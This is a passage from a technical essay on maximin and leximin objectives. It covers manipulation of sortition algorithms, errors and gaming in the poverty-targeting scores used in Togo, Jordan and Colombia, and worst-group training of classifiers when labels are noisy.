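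Copying the pool probably makes Leximin look worse than it would in a larger real pool, because a combination missing from the original is missing from every copy. A real recruitment drive would probably find a few people with that combination. Suppose the pool in the example grows to 2,000, with 200 volunteers in each of the two smaller groups and 20 honest less concerned non-graduates. The liar is then one of 21 and has about a 21% chance of being selected.

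In all eight datasets, the new rules $p = 2$ and Minimax each gave at least one volunteer no chance of selection, which is the problem Leximin was meant to solve.

Baharav and Flanigan (2024), in *Fair, Manipulation-Robust, and Transparent Sortition*, try to control both ends at once. Their objective, Goldilocks, minimizes

$$\frac{\max_i \pi_i}{k/n} + \lambda\,\frac{k/n}{\min_i \pi_i},$$

where $\lambda$ sets how much low chances matter compared with high ones. They mostly use $\lambda = 1$. If liars make up a fixed fraction of the pool, the most any of them can gain under Goldilocks still shrinks as $1/\sqrt{n}$, whereas under Leximin it need not shrink at all. This guarantee requires that everyone had some chance before anyone lied, and that every type of volunteer in the pool is numerous.

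In seven of nine real pools, Goldilocks brought both the lowest and the highest chance of selection within 10% of the best possible value. In the hardest pool, Leximin's highest chance was 3.5 times the lowest achievable. Goldilocks reduced this to 1.38 times, but its lowest chance was only 70% of Leximin's. In four of the nine pools, the quotas guaranteed somebody a seat, so no objective could reduce the highest chance below 100%.

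Goldilocks seems a clear improvement for assigning seats, but it would be a bad objective for well-being. Chances of a seat have a fixed total, so lowering one person's chance always raises somebody else's. With well-being, which has no fixed total, an optimizer could improve its Goldilocks score by making the best-off person worse off without helping anyone.

### Drawing from all valid panels

de Azevedo and Gölz (2026), in *Maximally Random Sortition*, object to something else about Leximin. Because its lottery uses only a short list of panels, some people may almost always be selected together, and many valid panels have no chance at all. Their MaxEntropy algorithm gives every valid panel the same probability. The result is the same as drawing $k$ volunteers at random, checking the quotas, and starting again until a panel passes, although the algorithm uses a much faster method. This is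 easy to explain, which matters to practitioners. The Sortition Foundation's *Why Sortition Algorithms?* suggests that it may be worth giving up a little mathematical fairness for an algorithm that the public can understand more easily.

MaxEntropy produced a panel for 78 of 86 real selection problems within 20 minutes. On the 47 problems where de Azevedo and Gölz could compare fairness across all the algorithms, the lowest chance of selection averaged 3.4% under MaxEntropy, compared with 8.0% under Leximin, 7.7% under Goldilocks and 2.1% under Legacy. The highest chance averaged 90.9% under MaxEntropy and 97.5% under Leximin. MaxEntropy's panels also contained more distinct combinations of features. When the researchers left out one set of quotas, such as those for age, MaxEntropy's panels were more likely to meet the omitted quotas by chance.

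A second version of the algorithm keeps each person's chance of selection under Leximin but otherwise makes the lottery as random as possible. This achieves most of the gain in diversity, with about 10% more distinct combinations per panel than the original Leximin. But it has the same weakness as Leximin, because anyone who could guarantee themselves a seat by lying still can.

de Azevedo and Gölz also proved that, under assumptions like those for the $p$ rules, the possible gain from lying to MaxEntropy falls at the best possible rate, $1/n$. However, their bound on anyone's chance is $k/(\kappa^k n)$, where each of the common types must make up slightly more than a share $\kappa$ of the pool. With 30 seats and $\kappa = 0.1$, the bound is below 100% only if more than $3 \times 10^{31}$ people volunteer. Actual chances can be far lower than the bound, but the proof gives little reassurance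 about real pools.

We can work out what each rule does in the example when one of the 160 concerned graduates lies. In the last column, every group is ten times larger, but there is still only one liar.

| Rule | Liar's chance, 200 volunteers | Chance of each other concerned graduate, 200 volunteers | Liar's chance, 2,000 volunteers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leximin | 100% | 0.63% | 100% |
| MaxEntropy | 94% | 0.59% | 51% |
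| Goldilocks | 63% | 0.40% | 20% |
| Minimax | 24% | 0.15% | 2.5% |

MaxEntropy does badly with 200 volunteers because most valid panels include the liar, who can be paired with any of 159 people. In the table, the rules that resist manipulation by giving the liar a lower chance of selection also give the honest graduates a lower chance.

### Would better optimization or verification help?

The solver already finds Leximin's optimum, apart from small numerical errors, and that optimum guarantees the liar a seat, so better optimization would not fix Leximin.

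Exact optimization may even have made the problem worse. In the pool where Leximin's highest selection chance was 3.5 times the lowest achievable maximum, Legacy's was 2.18 times that maximum. But Legacy was not designed to maximize the lowest chance, so this comparison doesn't show what a weaker optimizer would do with the same objective.

Verification would help more. If organizers in the example could check education but not opinions, a concerned graduate could lie only by claiming to be less concerned. That graduate would compete with 20 others for 5 seats and have a 24% chance of selection instead of 100%. If organizers could check both, no one could gain by lying, but the 160 concerned graduates would again have no chance, because the quotas exclude them.

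Practitioners have told Baharav and Flanigan that some volunteers lie. These volunteers usually seem to act alone and to claim they belong to more marginalized groups, especially where the claim is hard to check. These reports are anecdotal, so we can't infer from them how common lying is.

Organizers could drop quotas on features they cannot check, but a climate assembly with no quota for opinions might consist almost entirely of people already worried about the climate. Dropping quotas may also do little to make Leximin harder to manipulate. When Flanigan, Liang and colleagues removed features from one real dataset, starting with those where volunteers differed most from the population, the possible gain from lying fell quickly under the other rules but stayed high under Leximin until the remaining features showed hardly any difference between the volunteers and the population.

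## Finding the poorest households by algorithm: errors in identifying the worst-off

A government that wants to pay its poorest households must first estimate who is worst-off, which the software that selects a citizens' assembly does not have to do. Where most people work informally, the government has no reliable income records, so it ranks people by a score built from available data. Togo and Jordan have run large cash programs this way. Neither program uses leximin, since each pays similar amounts to everyone below a cutoff. Leximin would need the same kind of ranking but would depend much more on the very lowest scores.

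### Togo's phone-based score

Togo's government launched Novissi, an emergency cash program, in April 2020 and first paid informal workers around the capital. It then wanted to reach the poorest people in rural areas but had no register of household incomes. Aiken, Bellue and colleagues (2022), who helped the government with the expansion, describe the targeting method in *Machine learning and phone data can improve targeting of humanitarian aid*.

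1. Wealth estimates from satellite images gave an average for each canton, the smallest administrative unit. The program covered the 100 poorest of 397 cantons.
2. The researchers surveyed 8,915 mobile subscribers by phone. They used a proxy means test, a formula that estimates consumption from facts such as which assets people own, to turn the answers into dollars a day.
3. A machine-learning model learned to predict this estimate from hundreds of features of people's phone records, such as nighttime calls, mobile money use and where they called from.
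4. The model scored every subscriber, and the program paid the registered people with the lowest scores.

There was enough money for 29% of the people who registered, so Aiken and colleagues calculated what share of the poorest 29% each method would miss, which they call its exclusion error. They did this for the rural program and for a hypothetical nationwide one.

| Method | Exclusion error, rural | Exclusion error, nationwide |
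|---|---|---|
| Phone records with machine learning | 53% | 50% |
| Total spending on calls and texts | 68% | 60% |
| Everyone in the poorest prefectures | 61% | 55% |
| Everyone in the poorest cantons | 67% | 52% |
| Informal workers, the original rule | 78% | 76% |
| The poorest occupations | 59% | 48% |
| Random choice | 70% | 71% |
| Proxy means test for every household | not available | 37% |

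The phone score was the best method the government could have used in rural areas, and the original rule would have done worse than a lottery. But the score missed more than half of the people it was meant to find.

The rural figure may also be too optimistic. The phone survey didn't measure consumption, so the researchers counted people as poor if the proxy means test ranked them among the poorest. That test explains only about 48% of the variation in consumption nationwide, and a version built for rural areas explains 17%. The nationwide figures use measured consumption, but only for households that the researchers could match to phone records. Households that gave no phone number consumed $1.75 a day on average, compared with $2.56 for those that gave one.

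Even a perfect score would have missed eligible people who did not register. About 40% of eligible people tried to register, and 72% of those succeeded. If the poorest people registered at the same rates, only 29% of them reached the scoring stage, and 47% of those were identified by the phone score, or about 14% of all the poorest people.

### Jordan's ranking formula

Jordan's National Aid Fund runs the Unified Cash Transfer program, formerly called Takaful, with World Bank support. Human Rights Watch's *Automated Neglect* (2023) reports that the Fund first screens out households that fail basic conditions. It then estimates the income of the rest from 57 indicators, including housing, health, livestock, and water and electricity use. The Fund would not disclose the full list of indicators or their weights.

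Janz and Nimeh (2025), in *Harnessing Administrative Data for Impact*, give the formula that turns this estimate into a score:

$$\text{score} = \frac{\max(\text{estimated income},\ \text{reported income})}{\text{household size}}.$$

Households qualified if their score was at most about 119 dinars per person a month and they passed all eleven filters. One filter excluded anyone with a car less than five years old.

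Taking the larger of two incomes makes it harder for applicants to qualify by understating their income, but it also raises scores. If both figures are right on average and have independent errors with a standard deviation of 10, the larger one is too high by 5.6 on average. Reported income can also be too high. Ten applicants told Human Rights Watch that they had overstated their income or understated their expenses because the online form rejected applications in which expenses exceeded income. The Fund says it allows a difference of about 20%.

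Two other rules cause larger errors for particular people. When a household has no recorded income, the system enters 220 dinars, the minimum wage. A person who lives alone with no income therefore scores at least 220 under the formula and cannot qualify. The Fund also counts only Jordanian citizens as household members. Human Rights Watch describes a Jordanian woman with an Egyptian husband, four children and a family income of 300 dinars. Dividing by all six people gives 50 dinars each, but the formula gives at least 300 because it counts only her. More data of the same kind would not correct either error.

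Jordan's algorithm has no published exclusion error to compare with Togo's, and Human Rights Watch has asked the government to publish one. Human Rights Watch cites an International Labour Organization finding that Jordan's social assistance reaches less than a third of officially poor people, whereas *Jordan's National Aid Fund Cash Transfer Program* (World Bank, 2024) put coverage of the poor at 62% in 2021. Emergency pandemic payments to 160,000 households that year may explain part of the difference.

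Coverage also depends on the budget. More than 400,000 households applied for 120,000 places in the first half of 2022, so even a perfect ranking would have turned away at least 280,000. The World Bank book *Revisiting Targeting in Social Assistance* points out that some exclusion is inevitable when money is short, and that every place given to a household that isn't poor could have gone to a poor one.

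Janz and Nimeh found that about 2.5% of households that qualified by rank went unpaid, while 1.3% of those that did not qualify received money. These low figures show that the Fund mostly followed its own ranking, but they don't measure whether the ranking was right. Janz and Nimeh recommend using estimated income alone, and the Fund was revising its model in summer 2024. The program has kept growing, and Zawya reports that the Fund's monthly transfers reached 248,912 households in 2025. A 2026 policy brief from the research network ERF still lists the poorest female-headed households first among those whom Jordan's social protection leaves out.

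### Why the lowest score is partly bad luck

Even unbiased scores lead to mistakes about the worst-off person. Suppose people's true well-being is normally distributed with mean 100 and standard deviation 15. Each score adds an independent, normally distributed error with mean zero and standard deviation 10. An optimizer uses these scores to look for the worst-off person among a million.

1. The variances add up, so the scores have a standard deviation of $\sqrt{15^2 + 10^2} \approx 18.0$.
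2. The lowest of a million draws from a normal distribution is, on average, about 4.86 standard deviations below the mean. The lowest score is therefore about $100 - 4.86 \times 18.0 \approx 12$.
3. Real differences make up $225/325$, or 69%, of the variance in scores. With normal distributions, a person's expected true level is therefore $100 + 0.69 \times (\text{score} - 100)$. For the person with the lowest score, this is about 39.
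4. The truly worst-off person is at about $100 - 4.86 \times 15 \approx 27$.

The person with the lowest score is badly off, but about 27 points better off than the score indicates. About 26 of the million people are truly below 39. The person who is truly worst off has only about a one-in-ten chance of having the lowest score.

| People searched | Lowest score | That person's expected true level | Gap | True level of the worst-off person |
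|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 42 | 60 | 18 | 51 |
| 1,000,000 | 12 | 39 | 27 | 27 |

In general, the gap is

$$c_n \, \frac{\sigma_e^2}{\sqrt{\sigma_w^2 + \sigma_e^2}},$$

where $\sigma_w$ is the spread of true well-being, $\sigma_e$ is the spread of the errors, and $c_n$ is how many standard deviations the lowest of $n$ draws lies below the mean on average. This number is 3.24 for a thousand people and 4.86 for a million. An optimizer that searches more people with the same data finds somebody who is truly worse off, but it also exaggerates that person's hardship more.

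### Averages, Atkinson sums and leximin

The same errors nearly cancel when averaged across a million people, so the average score is typically within about 0.01 of the true average.

An Atkinson sum is more sensitive to errors, because an error that lowers a score changes the sum more than an equal error that raises it. The errors lower the equally distributed equivalent from 98.8 to 98.3 at $\gamma = 1$, and from 97.6 to 96.5 at $\gamma = 2$. The minimum falls much further, from 27 to 12.

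That comparison makes the Atkinson sum look better than it is, because an optimizer also uses the weights to decide whom to help. A person at 12 gets about 3 times the weight of a person at 39 when $\gamma = 1$, and about 10 times when $\gamma = 2$. At $\gamma = 10.95$, the value from the English health survey, the ratio is about 330,000, and the lowest scorer among a million people typically accounts for around four-fifths of the sum. So a strongly prioritarian objective has nearly the same problem as leximin, while a mild one largely avoids it.

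Under leximin, errors in the scores affect both who gets help and how much they get. Suppose an optimizer can raise everyone's score to at least 50. The lowest scorer receives 38 units, which brings their expected true level to 77. A person whose true level and score are both 27 receives 23 units and reaches 50, while another person at 27 with a score of 51 receives nothing.

### Colombia after officials learned the formula

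People can also create errors on purpose. In the 1990s Colombia began interviewing poor households and giving each family a score from 0, the poorest, to 100. Urban families with a score of 47 or less could get subsidized health insurance. Camacho and Conover (2010), in *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility*, studied the records of about 18 million people in urban areas.

The central government showed local officials how to calculate the score sometime after July 1997. From 1998, far more people had scores just below 47 than just above it, and this gap grew over time. The researchers found no such gap when they applied the same formula to household surveys from 1993, 1997 and 2003, in which nobody had a reason to cheat. The gap was also larger where mayoral elections were closer, which fits the researchers' view that politicians were trading eligibility for votes.

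Camacho and Conover also looked for families in the same town and month whose answers were almost identical. They found about 415,000 people with suspicious answers, and 97% of them were below the cutoff. One town recorded interviews with about 45,000 people on a single day, all with a score of 31. By the researchers' rough estimate, three million of the country's about 40 million people had their scores changed.

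This is strong evidence of cheating, but it does not show how much harm the cheating did. Camacho and Conover note that some of the people with altered scores may have needed the insurance, but add that trading favors for votes usually wastes public money.

A cutoff at least limits what a family can gain from a false score. A family that lowers its score from 50 to 46 qualifies, and would gain nothing more by lowering it to 0. Under leximin, every further reduction raises the family's priority. Colombia's records contain a highly unlikely number of families with zero on every component of the score, including 14,354 families in eight towns. Leximin applied to those scores would have put these families ahead of almost everyone else in the country.

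### Shrinking estimates toward the mean

The standard remedy for accidental errors is to replace each score with the person's expected true level, as in step 3 above. Statisticians call this shrinkage because it pulls extreme scores toward the mean. A score of 12 becomes 39, so the optimizer no longer overestimates the hardship of the person it finds.

Shrinkage leaves the order of the scores unchanged when everyone's score is equally reliable, so leximin still picks the same person, who is probably not the worst-off. Shrinkage does improve the optimizer's estimate of how much help that person needs.

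Shrinkage also makes the population look more equal than it is. The lowest shrunken estimate is 39, although someone's true level is about 27. To measure how badly off the worst-off person is, an optimizer should estimate the lowest true level in the population instead of taking the lowest individual estimate. Similarly, a prioritarian optimizer should average $g$ over each person's possible true levels, because applying $g$ to the expected level understates how much priority someone of uncertain well-being deserves.

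Models like Togo's already do much of this shrinking. A model trained to predict consumption as accurately as possible predicts values closer to the average when its data are weak, so its predictions vary less than real consumption does. This keeps it from exaggerating the poverty of the people with the lowest scores, but it also leads it to overestimate the consumption of many very poor people.

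Shrinking scores toward the national mean changes their order when some scores are less reliable than others. Suppose one person scores 40 with an error of the usual size and another scores 30 with an error twice as large. Their shrunken estimates are 58 and 75, so the person with the lower score now counts as better off. This reordering is correct if the reliability of people's data is unrelated to poverty. In Togo, however, people with little or no phone data tended to be poorer, so pulling their estimates toward the national mean would hide the people the program was looking for. A designer should instead pull their estimates toward the average for people with equally thin data. Finding that average requires a survey that does not depend on phones.

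Shrinkage also does little to protect against deliberate cheating. The formula for accidental errors would raise Colombia's false zeros somewhat but leave them at the bottom.

### Helping a broad group

An agency can also help everyone with a low score instead of looking for the single worst-off person. In the example with a million people, this makes the errors matter less.

| Who gets help | Average score | Average true level | Average true level of the worst-off group of that size | Share of that group missed |
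|---|---|---|---|---|
| The lowest scorer | 12 | 39 | 27 | about 90% |
| The lowest 1% | 52 | 67 | 60 | 58% |
| The lowest 10% | 68 | 78 | 74 | 40% |
| The lowest 29% | 79 | 85 | 82 | 27% |

(For the lowest scorer, the last column is the chance of missing the worst-off person.)

Togo's phone score is much less accurate than the score in the example. Its correlation with the survey measures of poverty is between 0.41 and 0.46, while the example's score has a correlation of 0.83 with the true level. When Aiken and colleagues averaged predicted consumption over whole prefectures, the correlation with survey averages rose to 0.92, because individual errors cancel. But an accurate average doesn't show who is poor within a prefecture, and in the rural program, paying everyone in the poorest prefectures missed more poor people than the phone score did.

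If an agency spreads the same budget over a broader group, each person gets less. Paying everyone below the cutoff the same amount also gives up leximin's aim of helping the very worst-off most. That seems a sensible concession when the agency can't tell who they are.

### Universal payments

If the agency pays everybody, it doesn't need a ranking. Aiken and colleagues compared universal payments with targeted ones for a budget of $4 million and 154,238 registered people. They scored each option with an Atkinson-form sum over people's consumption. Every targeting method scored higher than universal payments, provided the program chose the right number of recipients.

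A universal payment would give each person about $26. Paying only 29% of people would give them about $89 each. Because the phone score wrongly excludes 53% of poor people, a poor person would receive $42 on average, which is still more than the universal payment.

Leximin would probably favor the universal payment, which raises everyone by $26. Targeting misses more than half of the poorest 29%, so somebody at or very near the bottom would almost certainly get nothing. An objective that gives absolute priority to the worst-off can therefore require paying rich and poor the same amount, because the optimizer's data can't reliably identify the poorest.

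Human Rights Watch recommends universal benefits for Jordan because they are easier to understand and need far less personal data. It cites an estimate by the consultancy Development Pathways that benefits for all children, older people and people with disabilities would cost 280 million dinars in the first year, rising to slightly above 2% of GDP by 2035. The existing cash transfer program had a budget of 240 million dinars in 2023. But a poor adult of working age with no children and no disability would get nothing from these benefits. People would also still have to register, which was a bigger obstacle in Togo than the algorithm.

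### When better measurement would help

More accurate measurement quickly reduces accidental errors. If an AI system cut the standard deviation of the errors in our example from 10 to 5, the gap between the lowest score and the expected true level of the person who received it would fall from 27 to about 8. At a standard deviation of 2, the gap would be just over 1.

Collecting data more often would also help, because households move in and out of poverty. Development Pathways (2025), which favors universal benefits, reports in *Building a Comprehensive Social Security System* that more than 70% of the households in Jordan's poorest fifth in 2017 had not been there in 2010. In Togo, using a model or phone data about 18 months out of date reduced the share of payments that went to the right people by 10 to 14%, which nearly eliminated the phone score's advantage over choosing recipients by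 area.

Gaming can easily undo such gains when the objective depends on the lowest score. Suppose an AI system has halved the errors, and a thousand ordinary people in the million then learn to lower their scores by 40. The lowest score is then about 9 and almost certainly belongs to one of them. The lowest scorer's expected true level is about 54, compared with 39 when the errors were twice as large and nobody cheated. In a program for the lowest-scoring 29%, the same thousand people could take at most 1,000 of the 290,000 places.

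Better measurement helps most when the data are hard to fake. In Jordan, owning an old car can count against an applicant, and a community activist told Human Rights Watch that six or seven cars registered in the activist's name belonged to other people. Linking more government records would not reveal this, because the registrations are official. A poor family might also lower its score honestly by selling a car it needs to fetch water, but this would make the family worse off.

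Keeping the formula secret makes cheating harder, and Colombia kept its new one secret when it replaced its score in 2003. Janz and Nimeh think Jordanian households can hardly aim for the cutoff because they don't know the weights. But secrecy also makes it harder for applicants to discover errors, such as the system counting a family of six as one person.

Checking a small number of people carefully may do more good than scoring everybody slightly better. In the example, an agency that visited roughly the 500 lowest scorers and measured their well-being accurately would have about a 90% chance of finding the worst-off person in the million. The visits would also expose many false scores. Jordan already visits applicants, but Janz and Nimeh note that it often skips those who appear far from eligible. These visits can catch people who are better off than their scores suggest, but they will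 miss most people whose scores are too high.

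## Training classifiers for their worst group: when noise looks like disadvantage

In Togo and Jordan, a model scored people and a rule then decided whom to pay. Engineers can also apply maximin earlier, while training the model. A classifier is a model that sorts inputs into categories, such as scans into healthy and diseased. Training adjusts the model to reduce its loss, which measures how far its predictions are from the recorded labels. Standard training minimizes the average loss over all examples, so the model can do very badly on a small group without raising the average much.

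Worst-group training, also called group distributionally robust optimization, minimizes the loss of whichever group has the highest loss:

$$\min_\theta \max_g L_g(\theta),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's adjustable settings and $L_g$ is the average loss in group $g$. If a lower loss counts as a higher level of well-being, this is maximin with groups in place of people. Cousins (2023), in *Algorithms and Analysis for Optimizing Robust Objectives in Fair Machine Learning*, derives the objective from Rawls's veil of ignorance, as a game in which one player designs a world and an opponent then gives that player the worst place in it. There is also a leximin version.

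### The reweighting algorithm

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues made worst-group training work for large neural networks in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019). They tested it on three datasets. For the first, Waterbirds, they pasted photographs of birds onto backgrounds of water or land. Waterbirds usually got water and landbirds usually got land, so a model could score well using only the background. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images showed a waterbird on land. On the second, CelebA, the model had to tell blond hair from dark hair in photographs of celebrities, with few blond men to learn from. On the third, MultiNLI, it had to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Words like "never" usually signal a contradiction in that dataset.

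Their algorithm keeps a weight for each group and repeats these steps:

1. It draws a training example and calculates the model's loss on it.
2. It multiplies the weight of that example's group by $e^{\eta \times \text{loss}}$, where $\eta$ is a small positive number, and rescales all the weights so that they add up to 1.
3. It adjusts the model to reduce the loss on that example, in proportion to the group's new weight.

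Training gives more weight to groups with high losses, so the model learns more from them. At first, this hardly helped. A large network can memorize its training examples, which brings every group's training loss, including the highest, close to zero. There is then almost no loss left to reduce, even if the model fails on new images of waterbirds on land. Sagawa and colleagues needed strong regularization to keep the model from fitting its training data perfectly, so they either penalized large parameter values heavily or stopped training early. The table gives accuracy on new examples from the worst group.

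| Dataset | Standard, full training | Worst-group, full training | Standard, stopped early | Worst-group, stopped early |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 60.0% | 76.9% | 6.7% | 86.0% |
| CelebA | 41.1% | 41.1% | 25.0% | 88.3% |
| MultiNLI | 65.7% | 66.4% | 66.0% | 77.7% |

With early stopping, worst-group training lowered average accuracy by at most about three percentage points. That is a good trade, and far less extreme than those in Harsanyi's examples. But these results depend on the labels being mostly correct.

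### When the labels are wrong

Suppose a hospital trains a classifier on two groups of patients. The clean group's labels are all correct, but a random 30% of the noisy group's labels are wrong. Even a model that diagnoses everyone correctly will disagree with 30% of the noisy group's labels. The hospital can choose between two models.

| Model | Measured error, noisy group | Measured error, clean group | Wrong diagnoses, noisy group |
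|---|---|---|---|
| A | 31% | 2% | 2.5% |
| B | 30% | 29% | 0% |

Worst-group training ranks B above A because B's worst-group error is 30% and A's is 31%. Switching from A to B lowers the noisy group's measured error by one percentage point but raises the clean group's by 27.

The last column shows that this is misleading. If a model misdiagnoses a share $e$ of the noisy group, its measured error there is $0.7e + 0.3(1-e) = 0.3 + 0.4e$. A measured error of 31% therefore means $e$ is 2.5%. Model A serves the two groups almost equally well, and the noisy group looks disadvantaged only because some of its labels are wrong.

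The reweighting algorithm would quickly stop learning from the clean group. Suppose it uses the error rate as the loss, updates both weights at every step and sets $\eta = 0.01$. Under model A, the noisy group's loss is 0.29 higher, so after 2,000 steps its weight is $e^{5.8}$, or about 330, times the clean group's. The clean group starts to regain weight only when its error rises above the noisy group's.

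The noisy group keeps its priority however little it can gain, like the patient in the hospital model who absorbs resources for almost no benefit. But that patient really was badly off, while the noisy group may only look that way. Collecting more data of the same kind doesn't help, because wrong labels raise a group's average loss and a larger sample only measures the higher loss more precisely. In Togo, by contrast, random errors in the scores largely cancelled out in a prefecture's average.

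Average loss avoids this problem. Hastings, Jung and colleagues (2024), in *Taking a Moment for Distributional Robustness*, explain why for squared error. Let $h(X)$ be the model's prediction and $h_0(X)$ the true average outcome for people with characteristics $X$. Then, within a group,

$$\mathbb{E}[(h(X)-Y)^2] = \mathbb{E}[(h(X)-h_0(X))^2] + \text{noise},$$

where $Y$ is the recorded outcome and the noise term is the same for every model. In a utilitarian average, that term adds the same constant to every model's score and cannot change their order. Maximin compares the levels of different groups, and the noise term can be large for one group and small for another.

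Giving the worst group less priority helps too. If the two groups are weighted equally, a power mean of their losses, which Cousins also considers, ranks A above B until the power $p$ reaches about 15.

### Experiments with wrong labels

Hastings and colleagues tested worst-group training on CelebA after adding noise to the two largest groups, dark-haired women and dark-haired men. They replaced half of these groups' labels with coin flips, so about a quarter ended up wrong. They compared worst-group training with a method that measures each group against the best result it could have reached. The table shows how many percentage points each group's accuracy fell below its best reachable accuracy.

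| Group | Worst-group training | Measured against each group's best |
|---|---|---|
| Dark-haired women (noisy) | 3.6 | 3.6 |
| Dark-haired men (noisy) | 2.8 | 4.0 |
| Blond women | 14.6 | 6.8 |
| Blond men | 28.9 | 10.0 |

Worst-group training gained 1.2 points for dark-haired men but lost nearly 19 for blond men, the rare group it usually helps on this dataset. Without the added noise, both methods left the worst group 10 points below its best.

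Noise can also do harm when it affects every group at the same rate. Jo, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise*, flipped training labels at random. With worst-group training on Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy fell from 90.6% with no added noise to 72.9% with 10% of labels flipped and to 52.2%, hardly better than guessing, with 30% flipped. On CelebA, it fell from 89.3% to 54.8% with 30% flipped.

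This may be partly because a bird's label helps determine its group. Suppose 3,000 training images show landbirds on land. If we flip 10% of all labels and group the images by their new labels, about 300 of these landbirds join some 50 real waterbirds in the group recorded as "waterbirds on land". Mislabeled images then make up most of the group the algorithm is supposed to help.

Some methods that lack group labels guess which examples belong to a minority and give those examples more weight. Panaitescu-Liess, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Like Oil and Water*, found that such methods also give more weight to examples that an attacker has corrupted. In one case, this raised the attack's success rate from 0% to over 97%. Defenses that remove suspicious examples also remove real minority examples, which in one test reduced accuracy for the minority from 55% to 41%.

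### Subtracting the best reachable loss

The method in the right-hand column of the CelebA table comes from Agarwal and Zhang (2022), in *Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift*. They subtract from each group's loss the lowest loss that any available model could reach for that group, $L_g^*$. The difference is the group's excess risk, and they minimize the highest one:

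$$\min_\theta \max_g \left[ L_g(\theta) - L_g^* \right].$$

In the hospital example, the lowest achievable error is 30% for the noisy group and, say, 2% for the clean group. Model A's excess risks are then 1 and 0 percentage points, while model B's are 0 and 27, so A now has the lower worst-group excess risk.

Agarwal and Zhang illustrate the difference with two groups of numbers. In the first group, every number is 0.1. In the second, each number is 0 or 1 with equal probability, so the average is 0.5. A learner must use either 0.3 or 0.6 as its estimate for both groups, and its loss is the squared error. An estimate of 0.3 gives an average loss of 0.04 in the first group and 0.29 in the second, while 0.6 gives 0.25 and 0.26. Worst-group training selects 0.6 because its highest group loss is 0.26 rather than 0.29. The estimate for the first group is then off by 0.5, in exchange for a reduction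 of 0.03 in the loss of a group where no estimate could do well. Minimizing the worst excess risk selects 0.3.

The correction matters less when groups have similar best reachable losses. Konti, Tschand and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Across Heterogeneous Feature Spaces with Group Robustness*, used excess risk in medical models for groups of patients who had taken different sets of tests. On a US health survey where the groups' best losses differed by only about 0.04, ordinary worst-group training on the tests that everyone had taken had a slightly lower worst-group loss than their method (0.523 against 0.548). On breast scans, their method had a worst-group loss of 1.05, while three rival methods for such data had losses between 2.4 and 3.7. But their model also shares information between groups in a new way, so excess risk may not explain all of the improvement.

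### Estimating the best reachable loss

Nobody knows $L_g^*$ in advance. The direct way to estimate it is to train a separate model for each group and use that model's loss, but this is slow. Even on CelebA, with only four groups, it took Hastings and colleagues about 12.5 hours, compared with under 5 hours for worst-group training. Their alternative took about 7.5 hours and matched the worst-group result on the noisy data. In *Efficient Stochastic Approximation of Minimax Excess Risk Optimization*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2023) train the separate models alongside the main one and keep updating the estimates. They proved that the resulting error shrinks almost as fast as possible when the losses are convex, but neural network losses generally are not.

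A small group's few patients give only a rough estimate of its best reachable loss, and an estimate that is too high hides part of the group's disadvantage. Konti and colleagues therefore lower each estimate by a margin that is larger for smaller groups. For a Swiss hospital with 123 patients, the margin cut the estimate from 0.237 to 0.027. If the first figure was right, this made the hospital's excess risk look 0.21 too high, so a correction meant to protect small groups can again make uncertainty look like disadvantage. In this test, where each hospital could use only its own set of measurements, their method had a higher worst excess risk than the methods it was compared with, and they think the unreliable estimates are a likely reason.

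In *Minimax Regret Learning for Data with Heterogeneous Sub-populations*, Mo, Tang and colleagues (2024) prefer to compare each group with its own best model. Comparing every group with the same baseline model would avoid separate estimates, but they point out that it pulls the trained model toward the baseline, so the result depends on choosing a good one. They apply their method to data from hundreds of kidney transplant centers.

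### When every available model serves a group badly

Using excess risk means that a group has to accept the lowest loss a model can reach for it. This is reasonable if that loss comes from wrong labels, but much less so if it comes from poor care.

Konti and colleagues proved that if two groups come from the same population and one has taken extra tests, the lowest loss reachable for that group is no higher than for the other, provided its models can ignore the extra tests. Suppose a rural clinic records only blood pressure, while a city hospital also records a scan. Every label is correct, and the lowest reachable error is 30% at the clinic and 5% at the hospital. One model has an error of 31% at the clinic and 8% at the hospital, and another has 32% and 7%. Worst-group training selects the first model. Minimizing the worst excess risk selects the second, because its largest gap above the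 lowest reachable error is 2 points instead of 3. That choice reduces errors for the hospital's patients by increasing them for the clinic's, who are already misdiagnosed about four times as often.

The clinic's measured error is 31%, the same as the noisy group's under model A. Most of the noisy group's measured errors were mistakes in the records, but all of the clinic's are wrong diagnoses. An optimizer given only losses can't distinguish the two cases, so someone has to check the labels. If the labels are correct, the right response may be to buy the clinic a scanner, which an optimizer that can only choose between models can't do.

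Minimizing the worst excess risk is still a form of maximin, so it can also require extreme trade-offs. Agarwal and Zhang acknowledge this with an example of three models. The table uses 0.01 for a small quantity in their example.

| Model | Loss, group 1 | Loss, group 2 | Worst loss | Worst excess risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.6 |
| Y | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Z | 0.51 | 0.4 | 0.51 | 0.51 |

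Worst-group training chooses Z, which the paper calls arguably the right choice. Minimizing the worst excess risk selects Y, which leaves group 1 better off by a hundredth of a unit and group 2 worse off by half a unit.

The choice also depends on model X, which neither method selects. Without X, the best reachable loss for group 1 would be 0.5, the worst excess risk of Z would be 0.01, and Z would win. The rule that minimizes people's largest complaint has the same weakness. If a more powerful search finds X, the choice changes and group 2's loss rises from 0.4 to 0.9, even though nobody deploys X.

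### Larger models and more training

A larger model can reduce the conflict between groups. If it can recognize which group a patient belongs to, it may reach an error of 30% in the noisy group and 2% in the clean one. Maximin ranks this model equal to B, and leximin ranks it above B. But if its error in the noisy group is 30.1%, both rules still rank B higher.

Using a larger model or training it longer does not solve the problem of noisy labels. Larger models are better at memorizing wrong labels, and with enough training the noisy group's training loss falls to zero. The group then no longer dominates, but the objective has no effect, as Sagawa and colleagues found. Strong regularization makes the objective work again by preventing memorization, which also restores the noisy group's high loss.

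Excess-risk training can also fail when a network can memorize every training label. Agarwal and Zhang estimate the best reachable loss from the training data. For such a network that estimate is zero, and subtracting it leaves plain worst-group training. Konti and colleagues avoid this by measuring the best reachable loss on patients held out of training.

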